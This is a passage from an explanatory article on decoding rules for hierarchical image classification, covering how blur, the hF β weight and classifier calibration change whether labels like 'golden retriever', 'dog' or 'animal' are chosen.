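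The choice of a golden retriever as the true label also favors the answer "dog". If the same probabilities had come from a blurred tabby, argmax decoding would have been exactly right, with an hF1 of 1. "Animal" and "dog or cat" would also have been correct, but the two rules that answer "dog" would have been wrong.

### Level 2 again, with a different β

Changing the weight β in the hF score changes the answer at level 2 without changing any of the probabilities. In this table, each row adds the next most probable node to the answer, and the highest expected score in each column is in bold:

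| Nodes | Node added | p(n) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | root | 1.00 | 0.625 | 0.400 | 0.294 |
| 2 | animal | 0.74 | **0.725** | 0.580 | 0.483 |
| 3 | dog | 0.51 | 0.703 | **0.643** | 0.592 |
| 4 | Labrador | 0.27 | 0.630 | 0.630 | 0.630 |
| 5 | instrument | 0.26 | 0.579 | 0.618 | 0.662 |
| 6 | golden retriever | 0.24 | 0.539 | 0.604 | 0.686 |
| 7 | cat | 0.23 | 0.508 | 0.591 | **0.707** |
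| 8 | string | 0.13 | 0.469 | 0.563 | 0.704 |

With β = 0.5, which favours precision, the decoder outputs "animal", a more cautious label than the "dog" that majority decoding gives for the same photograph. "Dog" has a majority, but this decoder would choose it only if its probability were above 0.725 / 1.25 = 0.58.

With β = 2, which favours recall, the answer is "golden retriever, Labrador, cat or instrument". This covers all eight leaves, so it can't be wrong, but it gives 0 bits of information, the same as the root. Its expected score is still 0.707, compared with 0.294 for the root, because naming deeper nodes raises hF even when the list rules nothing out.

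The β = 2 decoder is still wrong when limited to one node. It makes the same mistake as argmax decoding and answers "Labrador", which has an expected score of 0.630, compared with 0.592 for "dog".

Lipton and colleagues found a related problem with ordinary F1. If an uninformative classifier gives every example the same probability, labelling every example positive maximises expected F1, however rare positives are. The eight-leaf tree with β = 1 behaves similarly if blur removes all the evidence and every leaf has a probability of 0.125. The best hF1 answer is then "animal or instrument", which again covers everything, with an expected score of 0.571. Majority decoding returns the root.

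Even the credit given to the root affects the choice of label. Zhao similarity gives the root no credit, and at level 2 its expected value is 0.507 for "Labrador" and 0.500 for "dog", so a decoder that maximises it picks the wrong breed. At level 3 the expected value is 0.436 for "dog" and 0.427 for "golden retriever". Over the four levels the decoder outputs "golden retriever" twice, then "Labrador", then "dog", so it moves to a coarser label only after naming the wrong breed.

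## What did the experiment with blurred images find?

On real photographs, as in the invented example, the results of different decoding rules diverge as the blur gets heavier. Plaud and colleagues ran already-trained networks on blurred test photographs, in an experiment presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. For each of six scores, they compared the decoder that maximises the score with simpler rules that don't depend on it. On most of the scores, the simpler rules did increasingly worse than that decoder as the blur increased.

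### The networks, the photographs and the blur

The test photographs come from two datasets:

| | tieredImageNet-H | iNaturalist 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 608 | 1,010 |
| Nodes in total | 843 | 1,190 |
| Depth of the deepest leaf | 12 | 7 |
| Test photographs | 15,200 | 40,737 |

The first group of networks is AlexNet, VGG-11, ResNet-18, DenseNet-121, Inception v3, ViT-B/16, Swin V2, ConvNeXt-Tiny and EfficientNetV2-S, all trained on ImageNet. The paper's text refers to ten networks but names nine. None is recent. Newer image models are much more robust to image degradation, so they would presumably need heavier blur before the decoding rules gave different labels as often.

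These nine networks have 1,000 classes, but the tree includes only 608 of them. Plaud and colleagues dropped the scores of the other 392 classes and applied the softmax to the rest, which is the same as dividing the remaining probabilities by their sum. This can change a label by giving a class a majority. For example, if a network assigns 0.42 to "hunting dog" and 0.20 to the dropped classes, "hunting dog" rises to 0.42 / 0.80 = 0.53. The effect is probably larger on blurred photographs, where the dropped classes are likely to have more of the probability.

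The second group consists of copies of ResNet-18, fine-tuned on one dataset or the other with different training methods:

- ordinary cross-entropy
- a version of cross-entropy that weights mistakes by their distance in the tree, at two settings
- soft labels, which give related classes a share of the target probability
- the loss from an object detector called YOLO-v2, which applies a separate softmax to each local group of classes
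- a method that places related classes close together in the network's feature space (on tieredImageNet-H only).

Together, the two groups give 20 combinations of network and dataset.

The six scores are tree distance, Wu-Palmer similarity, Zhao similarity and hF with β set to 0.5, 1 and 2. The eight simpler rules are argmax, majority, plurality, top-down, expected height, parent-weighted, expected information, and Deng and co-workers' version of expected information, which includes a bonus for being correct. Majority decoding is the best rule for tree distance, so for that score the comparison is between majority decoding and the other seven rules.

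The researchers used Gaussian blur and did not retrain the networks. They first resized the photographs, typically to 224 by 224 pixels, and then replaced each pixel with a weighted average of the 61-by-61 square around it. The blur level σ is the standard deviation, in pixels, of the Gaussian that sets the weights. At σ = 9, a single bright point spreads into a spot about 21 pixels wide at half its peak brightness, which is nearly a tenth of the picture's width.

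Blur levels 6 and 9 in the newer experiment are very heavy. Both are stronger than one Gaussian blur in the 2016 study by Vasiljevic and co-workers, which pushed the true class out of VGG-16's top five predictions for most photographs. That blur had a standard deviation of about 5 when scaled to the network's input size.

### One golden retriever at four blur levels

Plaud and colleagues illustrate the effect with a photograph of a golden retriever, classified by VGG-11:

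| Blur level | Expected hF1 | Majority | Argmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | golden retriever | golden retriever | golden retriever |
| 3 | golden retriever | golden retriever | golden retriever |
| 6 | hunting dog | hunting dog | wire-haired fox terrier (wrong) |
| 9 | hunting dog | carnivore | Persian cat (wrong) |

At blur 3, majority decoding still outputs "golden retriever", so that breed must have more than half of the probability. At blur 6, no single breed has a majority, but the hunting dogs together do. Argmax decoding picks a terrier, which is the wrong breed but is also a hunting dog in WordNet.

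At blur 9, "carnivore" has a majority of the probability, but "hunting dog" does not. Some of the probability has evidently moved to cats, since "Persian cat" is now the most probable leaf. "Carnivore" is still correct because it covers both dogs and cats.

The hF1 decoder's "hunting dog" is also correct at blur 9, and it is more specific. But VGG-11 gave it a probability of at most one half, so it was a gamble, like "dog" at the last level of the invented example.

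This photograph may also be unusually easy to classify. VGG-11 still favoured the right group of dogs at blur 6, which is a little surprising given how few true classes VGG-16 kept in its top five under weaker blur. Plaud and colleagues remark that even a human expert would struggle to name the breed at blur 9.

The paper's appendix has eight more photographs, labelled valley, rhinoceros beetle, magpie, cello, chime, swing, standard schnauzer and ox. They add examples beyond dogs, but nine photographs out of 15,200 are too few to establish how often a coarser label is correct when the specific one is wrong. Only the averages can establish that.

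### Scores on clear photographs

On unblurred images, the choice of decoding rule makes a small difference. The table below gives VGG-11's results on tieredImageNet-H. Higher hF is better. The last two columns are penalties, calculated as 100 minus the similarity in percent, so lower is better.

| Rule | hF, β = 0.5 | hF, β = 1 | hF, β = 2 | Wu-Palmer penalty | Zhao penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
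| Best rule for the score | 93.15 | 91.07 | 92.06 | 10.24 | 16.46 |
| Majority | 92.61 | 90.66 | 89.22 | 10.87 | 18.81 |
| Deng and co-workers | 92.10 | 90.64 | 89.70 | 10.77 | 17.07 |
| Expected information | 91.83 | 90.64 | 89.70 | 10.77 | 17.07 |
| Plurality | 91.59 | 90.92 | 90.44 | 10.45 | 17.11 |
| Expected height | 91.09 | 90.64 | 90.33 | 10.73 | 17.75 |
| Parent-weighted | 90.81 | 90.71 | 90.68 | 10.59 | 16.63 |
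| Argmax | 90.60 | 90.57 | 90.60 | 10.75 | 16.74 |
| Top-down | 90.50 | 90.56 | 90.70 | 10.74 | 16.86 |

Apart from the best rule, the decoding rules rank in almost exactly the opposite order for β = 2 as for β = 0.5. Among the simpler rules, majority decoding ranks first for β = 0.5 and last for β = 2, and top-down decoding does the opposite.

The ranking of argmax and majority decoding reverses as β changes because a wrong leaf label lowers both precision and recall, while a correct general label lowers only recall. Majority decoding therefore does well when β favours precision and badly when β favours recall.

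Argmax decoding's score hardly depends on β, at 90.60, 90.57 and 90.60 for the three values. If the predicted leaf and the true leaf are equally deep, they have the same number of ancestors, so precision equals recall and hF is the same for every β. This is exact in iNaturalist, where all leaves are equally deep. The ordinary ResNet-18 scores 87.84 with argmax decoding for all three values of β, while majority decoding's score falls from 90.93 to 88.30 to 86.35.

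Majority decoding's three scores for VGG-11 are consistent with a precision of about 94% and a recall of about 88%. Argmax decoding's scores are consistent with a precision and recall of about 91% each.

The eight-leaf tree shows how β changes the value of naming a breed. Suppose that a photograph certainly shows a dog. Naming the right breed scores 1 and naming the wrong one scores 0.75, whatever β is. The score for answering "dog" does depend on β:

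| β | Score for "dog" | Lost by "dog" if the breed guess was right | Gained by "dog" if the guess was wrong | Name the breed if its probability is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 43% |
| 2 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 16% |

Majority decoding uses a threshold of 50% for every β. When β = 0.5, this is slightly too low, so majority decoding names a breed a little too readily, though far less so than argmax decoding, which names one no matter how improbable it is. When β = 2, the threshold is much too high.

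The swap also occurs in networks other than VGG-11. In all 20 combinations of network and dataset, majority decoding beats argmax decoding for β = 0.5 and loses to it for β = 2. For β = 1, majority decoding wins in 13 combinations and argmax decoding in seven.

Plaud and colleagues report that the best rule typically beats the average of the other rules by 1% to 5%, and by about 10% for tree distance. These percentages are hard to compare across scores because they depend on whether a score is written as a penalty or a similarity. VGG-11's Wu-Palmer penalty is 10.24 with the best rule and 10.75 with argmax decoding, a gain of about 5%. Written as similarities, the same results are 89.76 and 89.25, a gain of 0.6%.

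The best rule still loses some comparisons on clear photographs, as it did with ConvNeXt-Tiny.

### Agreement maps

The decoding rules usually agree when a network is confident. Plaud and colleagues expected them to disagree more when the probabilities are spread out, and they drew agreement maps to show why.

An agreement map is a triangle in which each point represents one way of dividing the probability among three leaves. One leaf has all the probability at each corner, and the three have equal shares at the centre. The researchers applied two decoding rules at every point of a fine grid, colouring the point green if the rules gave the same label and red if they didn't. The map comparing majority and hF1 decoding is green near the corners, and red becomes more common towards the centre. Maps for the other rules and scores look broadly similar.

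The tree behind the maps has three leaves and five nodes. A tree of that size could have golden retriever and Labrador under "dog", with guitar directly under the root. Three points on its map work out as follows:

| golden retriever | Labrador | guitar | Majority label | Best hF1 answer | Expected hF1, majority | Expected hF1, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | golden retriever | golden retriever | 0.953 | 0.953 |
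| 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | dog | golden retriever | 0.740 | 0.763 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | dog | dog or guitar | 0.700 | 0.711 |

The rules agree at the first point, which is near a corner. They disagree at the other two, but majority decoding scores only 3% below the best score at the second point and less than 2% below it at the exact centre. A map shows only whether two labels differ, so a large red area doesn't necessarily mean a large loss. At the centre, the "best" answer covers every leaf, so it gives no information about the photograph.

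The blur experiment is based on the maps. If blur moves a network's probabilities towards the centre of the triangle, the rules should give different labels more often, and the choice of rule should matter more. Plaud and colleagues argue that blur moves the probabilities this way, but they don't measure it. The assumption is reasonable for blur, given how much VGG-16's entropy rose in the 2016 study. They also assume that the network's estimated probabilities move towards the centre along with the true ones, which is harder to defend when nobody has trained the network on blurred photographs.

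### How the averages changed with blur

Plaud and colleagues plot each decoding rule's relative loss as blur increases. Relative loss is the gap between a rule's result and the best rule's result, as a percentage of the best rule's result. On clear photographs, VGG-11's relative loss for β = 0.5 is 2.7% with argmax decoding and 0.6% with majority decoding. For β = 2, it is 1.6% with argmax and 3.1% with majority. The published curves show relative loss averaged over the networks and datasets, with 95% confidence intervals.

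The main finding is that the relative losses grow as the blur increases for tree distance and all three versions of hF, as expected from the agreement maps. A rule that is nearly as good as the best one on clear photographs can be noticeably worse than the best one on blurred photographs.

For hF, though, some of the growth probably comes from the extra credit that the score gives for naming deeper nodes. Consider the eight-leaf tree when blur has removed all the evidence and every leaf has a probability of 0.125. No rule knows anything about the photograph, yet their expected scores still differ:

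| β | Best expected hF | Argmax | Argmax's relative loss | Majority | Majority's relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.469 | 25% | 0.625 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.571 | 0.469 | 18% | 0.400 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.652 | 0.469 | 28% | 0.294 | 55% |

For β = 2, the best answer is "dog, cat, string or wind". It gives no more information than the root, which majority decoding returns, but it scores more than twice as high. None of the simpler rules can list several nodes. So a widening gap on hF, particularly for β = 2, is weaker evidence of more useful labels than it appears.

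Tree distance doesn't have this problem, since every answer is a single node. With no evidence, the expected distance is 3 steps from the root and 4.25 from any leaf, so a rule that allows only leaves does make a worse choice. The growing losses on tree distance are therefore the more convincing half of the result, provided one accepts tree distance as a measure of how bad a mistake is.

### The dip for Wu-Palmer and Zhao similarity

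For the two similarity scores, by contrast, the other rules' relative losses shrink as blur increases to about σ = 3, then start to grow. The best rule keeps a statistically significant lead throughout. Plaud and colleagues call the trend unexpected and do not explain it.

One possible cause is that relative loss divides the gap between two rules' penalties by the size of the penalty. Penalties are small on clear photographs, so a small gap is a large percentage. For VGG-11, the gap between argmax decoding and the best rule for Wu-Palmer is 0.51 points on a penalty of 10.24, or 5%. If blur raised the best rule's penalty to 30 and the gap to 1.2 points, the gap would more than double, but the relative loss would fall to 4%.

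That explanation is incomplete, because tree distance also starts with small penalties and its curves have no such dip. The scores also treat cautious answers differently. In the eight-leaf tree, tree distance penalises a leaf in the wrong top-level branch twice as much as the root, while Wu-Palmer similarity is zero for both. With no evidence, the best single node has a Wu-Palmer penalty of 70.0 and a leaf has 70.8, so always picking a leaf would raise the penalty by only about 1%.

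This might explain why moderate blur doesn't hurt the leaf rules much on the similarity scores, but it doesn't explain why the losses grow again after σ = 3. Plotting the raw penalties next to the relative losses would help separate these effects.

### Correctness, specificity and other damage

The curves also don't separate correctness from specificity. A relative loss of 10% could mean a score of 81 against 90 or 45 against 50, and readers can't tell from either pair how many labels were correct. Because hF1 can be higher for a wrong dog breed than for the correct label "animal", a decoder could raise its average hF1 on blurred photographs while giving fewer correct labels.

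Choosing a decoder for poor photographs would require two other curves, showing how often the labels are correct at each blur level and how much information they give. Based on the golden retriever figure, argmax decoding may lose correctness and majority decoding may lose specificity as blur increases, but the figure covers only one photograph.

Averaging over the networks also hides differences between them. On clear photographs, majority decoding considerably shortened AlexNet's average tree distance but not ConvNeXt-Tiny's. Blur might make the stronger networks behave more like AlexNet, but a combined average can't show whether it does.

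The experiment also tested only Gaussian blur, and the reasoning behind the agreement maps may not apply to other kinds of damage, because it relies on the probabilities moving towards the centre of the triangle. Heavy fog led another ImageNet network to label a quarter of its photographs "geyser". If the network gave that label a high probability, the probabilities had moved towards a wrong corner instead. The rules agree near a corner, so they would all return "geyser" and the relative losses would be close to zero.

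## How far can the probabilities behind a coarser label be trusted?

Every proof that a decoding rule is the best for its score assumes that the classifier's probabilities are true. Plaud and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs use the true distribution while their experiments use a network's estimate of it, and they leave improving the estimate to later work. If a majority decoder answers "dog" because p(dog) is 0.51, the answer is good only if about 51 in 100 such photographs show dogs.

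A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its predictions are right. It is overconfident if its labels are right less often than its probabilities imply, and underconfident if they are right more often.

### Measuring confidence and adjusting it

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a test set into bins by the probability of the top leaf, then compare each bin's average probability with the share of its top labels that are correct:

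ECE = Σ (share of photographs in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average probability in the bin|

Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs. For 600 of them, the top probabilities are around 0.95 and 90% of the labels are right. For the other 400, the top probabilities are around 0.60 and 50% of the labels are right. The gaps between probability and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.10. Weighting each gap by its group's share of the photographs gives an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.07. A perfectly calibrated classifier has an ECE of 0.

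ECE ignores the direction of the error. It also covers only the top leaf, so it doesn't show whether p(dog) is right. A classifier with a low ECE isn't necessarily useful. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a classifier is perfectly calibrated if it ignores the image and always returns the class frequencies.

Temperature scaling is the standard repair. It divides all of a network's scores by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax:

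pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the network's score for leaf i. A temperature T above 1 flattens the probabilities, and one below 1 sharpens them. Researchers fit T on labelled images held out from training, choosing the value that gives the lowest cross-entropy.

Temperature scaling divides every score by the same positive number, which keeps the leaves in the same order. The argmax label and its accuracy are therefore the same at every temperature. The other decoders compare probabilities with thresholds or use them to average scores, so their labels can change.

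### Too specific or too general

Suppose the probabilities in the eight-leaf example are true, so that among 100 photographs like this one, 40 show golden retrievers and 70 show dogs. An overconfident network might output them sharpened with T = 1/2, which squares each probability and rescales. An underconfident network might output them flattened with T = 2, which takes square roots before rescaling.

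| | Overconfident | Calibrated | Underconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| golden retriever | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| dog | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
| animal | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| Argmax label | golden retriever | golden retriever | golden retriever |
| Majority label | golden retriever | dog | animal |
| True chance that the majority label is right | 40% | 70% | 86% |
| True expected tree distance | 2.08 | 1.88 | 2.28 |

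With the overconfident network, majority decoding outputs the breed and is wrong 60% of the time, although a majority label should be right more often than not. With the underconfident network, it outputs "animal" when "dog" was safe enough. Both labels have a worse expected tree distance than "dog", and "animal" is the worse of the two here.

Wrong confidence can also move the majority label to a different branch. In the earlier example with one guitar at 0.30 and seven animals at 0.10 each, majority decoding returns "animal". Sharpening with T = 1/2 raises guitar to 0.56, which changes the label to "guitar".

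Expected-score decoders have the same weakness. The hF1 decoder names the breed from the calibrated probabilities above, but answers "dog" from the underconfident ones.

### Calibration on damaged images

In an older study, Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration gets worse as images degrade. They tested a ResNet-50 on 80 damaged ImageNet test sets, covering 16 types of damage at five levels each. The network's median ECE was 0.102, and a quarter of the sets gave at least 0.164. A temperature fitted on clean images lowered these figures to 0.072 and 0.129. Averaging the probabilities of ten separately trained networks instead lowered them to 0.032 and 0.053. In a separate test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated on moderate or heavy damage, so the gain from averaging apparently doesn't come from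 extra size alone.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer networks (ConvNeXt-B, BEiT-B/16 and EVA-S/14) with three older ones (ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin-S3-B). On clean ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt-B was more accurate than ViT-B/16 (86.2% against 81.8%) but had a much higher expected calibration error (ECE), at 0.094 against 0.038. The newer networks were mostly underconfident, meaning that their labels were right more often than their probabilities implied.

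As damage increased, accuracy fell for all six networks, but ECE rose for the older networks and fell for the newer ones. Hekler and colleagues explain this by a general tendency for damage to lower accuracy faster than confidence, which makes overconfident networks more overconfident and underconfident networks less underconfident. ConvNeXt-B was so underconfident initially that it remained underconfident even under severe damage.

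For a network like that, majority decoding would give needlessly general labels on clean photographs and labels closer to the ideal on damaged ones. For the older networks, the labels would tend to stay too specific as the image got worse.

The newer designs are probably not the reason for this. When Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on photographs of skin lesions, ECE rose with damage as usual. They attribute the ImageNet result to how the networks were trained, particularly the very large collections of similar photographs, but did not isolate a cause.

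More recent measurements still show the old pattern in some widely used networks. *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation*, a 2026 paper, tested a pretrained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C, averaging over 15 types of damage:

| Damage level | Accuracy, one network | ECE, one network | ECE, four networks averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 82.1% | 0.041 | 0.013 |
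| 1 | 73.8% | 0.042 | 0.015 |
| 3 | 62.7% | 0.060 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 53.0% | 0.075 | 0.016 |
| 5 | 39.9% | 0.096 | 0.009 |

The four-network average stayed well calibrated even when more than half of its labels were wrong, but averaging doesn't always work this well. On CIFAR-100-C, a collection of small damaged photographs in 100 classes, the calibration error of the same kind of average rose from 0.054 at damage level 1 to 0.171 at level 5.

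A network's calibration on clean images is a poor guide to its calibration on degraded ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 networks on satellite images with simulated cloud, blur and noise. The rank correlation between the networks' results on clean images and under medium cloud (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) was 0.39 for accuracy but 0.07 for calibration error (ECE). Swin-Tiny was the best calibrated under cloud but average under motion blur. Almost every network was overconfident, and more so as the damage got heavier.

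Damage can also make the probabilities unreliable while leaving the ranking of the classes useful. *CRS-Bench* (2026) reports this for several medical image models. One model's ECE on a set of retinal photographs rose by 0.128 on average and by 0.418 in the worst case. Across 43 pairings of model and dataset, losses in calibration and in the ability to tell classes apart correlated at only 0.63. Argmax decoding uses only the ranking, so it could keep working on images where majority decoding has started to fail.

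### Why a temperature fitted on clean images can fail

A fitted temperature corrects the average error in confidence on the images used to fit it. The correction is too small if image damage makes that error larger, and it adds to the error if damage reverses its direction.

Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, give an example of a correction that is too small. They fitted several methods on clean CIFAR-100 photographs and applied them unchanged to damaged ones. These are the ECEs for a ViT-B/16:

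| Damage level | No correction | One temperature | Temperature set by confidence rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | 0.108 | 0.094 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0.157 | 0.139 | 0.034 |
| 3 | 0.226 | 0.199 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 0.330 | 0.293 | 0.099 |

The single temperature removed only 11% to 13% of the error at every level. The last column is their own method, which gives each photograph a temperature of

T = a(1 − q) + b

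where q is the share of the calibration photographs whose top probability is no higher than this one's. The least confident predictions get the highest temperatures. Damage pushes more photographs into the low ranks, so they get stronger flattening without anyone refitting a and b. The error still more than quadrupled from clean images to level 5, but it started from a much lower point.

Hekler and colleagues found that the temperature fitted on clean images still helped the newer networks at levels 1 and 2. Compared with no correction, however, it raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5. This is probably because heavy damage removes the underconfidence that the temperature was fitted to correct. An underconfident network needs a temperature below 1, which sharpens its probabilities, and once the underconfidence is gone, this sharpening makes the network overconfident.

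The eight-leaf table shows how this would affect a label. Suppose T = 1/2 is the right correction for clean photographs, but the network's raw probabilities are already correct for a blurred one. Applying the correction would turn the calibrated column into the overconfident one, and majority decoding would replace the sensible label "dog" with a breed that is wrong 60% of the time.

No temperature can undo a shift towards a particular wrong class. If fog makes "geyser" the most probable leaf for a photograph of a dog, "geyser" stays the most probable at every temperature. Flattening the probabilities can at most move the majority label far enough up the tree to include both the dog and the geyser. Other corrections fitted on clean images fail too. In *Predicted Class Correction*, class lists built with thresholds from clean images included the true class for only 23% of images with the heaviest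 out-of-focus blur.

One alternative is to include some unfamiliar images when fitting the correction. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 classifiers on eight tasks and tested them on realistic changes, such as new hospital scanners and different places. Adding a few photographs of textures, unrelated to the task, improved calibration on the changed images but often worsened it on the original kind of image. When several networks were averaged, the extra photographs did not help, and correcting each network before averaging worked best.

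If the kind of damage is known in advance, an obvious approach to try is fitting the temperature on images damaged in the same way. A phone app that receives photographs with every degree of blur would need a separate temperature for each degree, or some way to estimate how blurred a photograph is.

### From leaf errors to node errors

The error in a node's probability is the sum of the errors in its leaves. If a network gives each of ImageNet's roughly 120 dog breeds a probability 0.002 too high on a photograph of a guitar, no single breed's probability looks wrong, but the probability of "dog" is about 0.24 too high. Goren and colleagues therefore apply temperature scaling to the leaves before adding them up, which they note is unusual.

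Errors in the leaf probabilities can also cancel. If the probability of golden retriever is 0.10 too high and that of Labrador is 0.10 too low, the two errors cancel in the total for "dog". A broader node can be better or worse calibrated than its leaves, depending on whether the misassigned probability stays within the group.

ECE on the top leaf doesn't distinguish these cases. Suppose the network gives golden retriever a probability of 0.40 on a set of photographs, and 40% of them do show golden retrievers, so the ECE is zero. It also gives Labrador 0.30, which brings "dog" to 0.70. If only 5% of the photographs show Labradors and the other 55% show cellos, guitars and cats, "dog" is right 45% of the time, and majority decoding, which relies on the 0.70, will be wrong more often than right. Futami and colleagues propose a branch-by-branch correction for this kind of error.

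Goren and colleagues also report that falling back to general labels consistently improved calibration in their study of more than 1,000 ImageNet classifiers. Part of that improvement is automatic, because the root label always has probability 1 and is always correct. A system that fell back to the root on every photograph would have an ECE of zero.

### Two networks that break the rule

Plaud and colleagues' tables allow a rough test of calibration on undamaged photographs. If the probabilities were true, the decoder matched to each score should win, apart from sampling noise. With 20 combinations of network and dataset and six scores, there are 120 comparisons. A simpler rule beats the matched decoder in 12 of them, and eight of the 12 come from just two networks, ConvNeXt-Tiny and EfficientNetV2-S:

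| Score | ConvNeXt-Tiny, matched | ConvNeXt-Tiny, best simpler rule | EfficientNetV2-S, matched | EfficientNetV2-S, best simpler rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree distance (lower is better) | 0.83 | 0.79, plurality | 0.74 | 0.72, plurality |
| Wu-Palmer penalty (lower is better) | 5.57 | 5.46, argmax | 5.10 | 4.96, argmax |
| Zhao penalty (lower is better) | 8.60 | 8.60, argmax | 7.89 | 7.81, argmax |
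| hF, β = 0.5 | 95.63 | 95.82, majority | 96.16 | 96.16, majority |
| hF, β = 1 | 95.13 | 95.22, argmax | 95.57 | 95.66, argmax |
| hF, β = 2 | 95.79 | 95.23, argmax | 96.21 | 95.67, argmax |

Argmax decoding also beats the matched rule on tree distance for both networks.

Some of these gaps are tiny, and the tables give no margins of error, so chance might explain any one of them. But the matched decoder's losses are all consistent with the networks' probabilities being too low, as plurality decoding's lead on tree distance already suggested. For ConvNeXt-Tiny with β = 0.5, the matched decoder may require a probability of up to 0.8, and majority decoding does better with a threshold of 0.5. The matched decoder keeps its lead for β = 2, where it already accepts specific labels at low probabilities.

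Underconfidence is therefore a good explanation, but nobody has shown it for these two networks. Hekler and colleagues found it in ConvNeXt-B, which is larger than ConvNeXt-Tiny and was trained on more data, so their result may not apply here.

The obvious suspect is label smoothing, a training method that replaces the usual target of 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest with

target = (1 − λ) × usual target + λ / number of classes

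With 1,000 classes, label smoothing with λ = 0.1 sets the training target to 0.9001 for the true class and 0.0001 for every other class. A network that learns these targets perfectly outputs a mixture of the true distribution and a uniform one, so it is underconfident by design. PyTorch's published training recipes for ConvNeXt-Tiny and EfficientNetV2-S use this value of λ.

The arithmetic suggests that label smoothing is not enough to explain the gap. Plaud and colleagues' rescaling to 608 classes undoes part of the smoothing, so a perfectly smoothed network would report 0.50 for a leaf whose true probability was about 0.53. Majority decoding would stop too early only at nodes with true probabilities between those two values, and each missed step would add less than 0.07 to the expected tree distance. With ConvNeXt-Tiny, majority decoding does worse than plurality decoding by 0.04 on average.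 Smoothing could account for that only if majority decoding missed more than half a step per photograph on average, which is hard to believe of a network that gets most photographs right.

Results from other networks also suggest that label smoothing isn't the whole cause. PyTorch's recipes for Swin V2 and ViT-B/16 include it at about the same strength, yet majority decoding is the best rule for tree distance on both. Inception v3 comes from the paper that introduced label smoothing, and its matched decoder does best on all six scores.

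The recipes also blend pairs of training images and their labels, which tends to lower confidence further, and label smoothing may matter only in combination with this or with very long training. The role of label smoothing is still a hypothesis. Fitting a temperature for each of the two networks and decoding again would test the broader explanation, that the networks are underconfident. If the best temperature is below 1 and the matched decoders then outperform the others, underconfidence was the problem. If they still do worse, the probabilities are probably divided wrongly between branches.

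### What a coarser label reveals about the network

The network outputs leaf probabilities on every photograph, even when the label changes from "golden retriever" to "dog". The decoder produces the broader label by moving up the class tree.

A decoder would also move up to coarser labels in a tree whose groups made no sense. If Labrador and cello trade places in the eight-leaf example, the node above golden retriever has a probability of 0.44 and the next one up has 0.60, so majority decoding returns a group of golden retrievers, cellos, tabbies and Persians. If the probabilities are accurate, this coarser label will be right 60% of the time. A coarse label, even a correct one, is therefore not evidence that a network represents dogs as a group.

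The network's mistakes would give better evidence. Coarse accuracy counts the argmax leaf as correct if it belongs to the right group, even if it is the wrong leaf. If blur hides a dog's breed but leaves it recognizable as a dog, coarse accuracy should fall more slowly than fine accuracy.

That comparison needs a control, because coarse accuracy falls more slowly in any tree. Suppose that a classifier's mistakes land at random among the other leaves. With fine accuracy a, K leaves in all and g leaves in each group,

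coarse accuracy = a + (1 − a) × (g − 1) / (K − 1)

Even when mistakes are random, coarse accuracy falls less than fine accuracy. With eight leaves grouped in pairs, a fall in fine accuracy from 90% to 30% lowers coarse accuracy from 91% to 40%, a drop of 51 points instead of 60. A fair test would shuffle the leaves among groups of the same sizes and check whether the real tree does better than the shuffled ones at each level of blur.

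There is fairly good evidence for some structure of this kind on undamaged images. Bilal, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017), in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?*, found that networks' confusions follow a hierarchy of similar classes. During training, early layers could separate broad groups quite well after only a few passes through the data, while later layers took much longer to develop features that separate individual classes. The shuffled-tree experiment by Bertinetto and colleagues also suggests such a structure.

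However, a network could separate broad groups, such as animals and instruments, by colour, texture and background alone, without anything like a concept of a dog. Whether it can still do so when the images are blurred depends on which features it uses.

In later work, Goren and colleagues compare networks by how much each gains when it can fall back to a general label instead of only answering or abstaining. They suggest that this gain may indicate which networks have learned the hierarchy better. Networks performed better with this fallback if they were trained on images paired with text, as CLIP is, on a larger version of ImageNet, or on the outputs of another network. The gain also depends on group sizes and on how well a network's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so it is indirect evidence about what the features represent.

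Building the hierarchy into the features does not guarantee better labels. One network in Plaud and colleagues' tables learned to place related classes close together, but its average tree distance with argmax decoding was 5.66, compared with 1.83 for the same design with ordinary training. Majority decoding reduced the 5.66 only to 4.18. The problem may be how the network's distances are converted to probabilities, rather than the features themselves.

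Plaud and colleagues' blur experiment doesn't include the shuffled-tree test. The test would be easy to add, because it needs only the leaf labels that their networks already produce at each level of blur.

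## Can a decoder hold its error rate steady as images get worse?

Unlike the decoders described so far, some methods let the user choose a target error rate, such as 5% of labels wrong, and then use labelled photographs to find a setting that meets it. These methods count actual mistakes, so they can meet the target even when the classifier's probabilities are wrong. But the count applies only to photographs like the labelled ones, so a setting found on sharp photographs can fail on blurred ones.

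### DARTS and the accuracy floor

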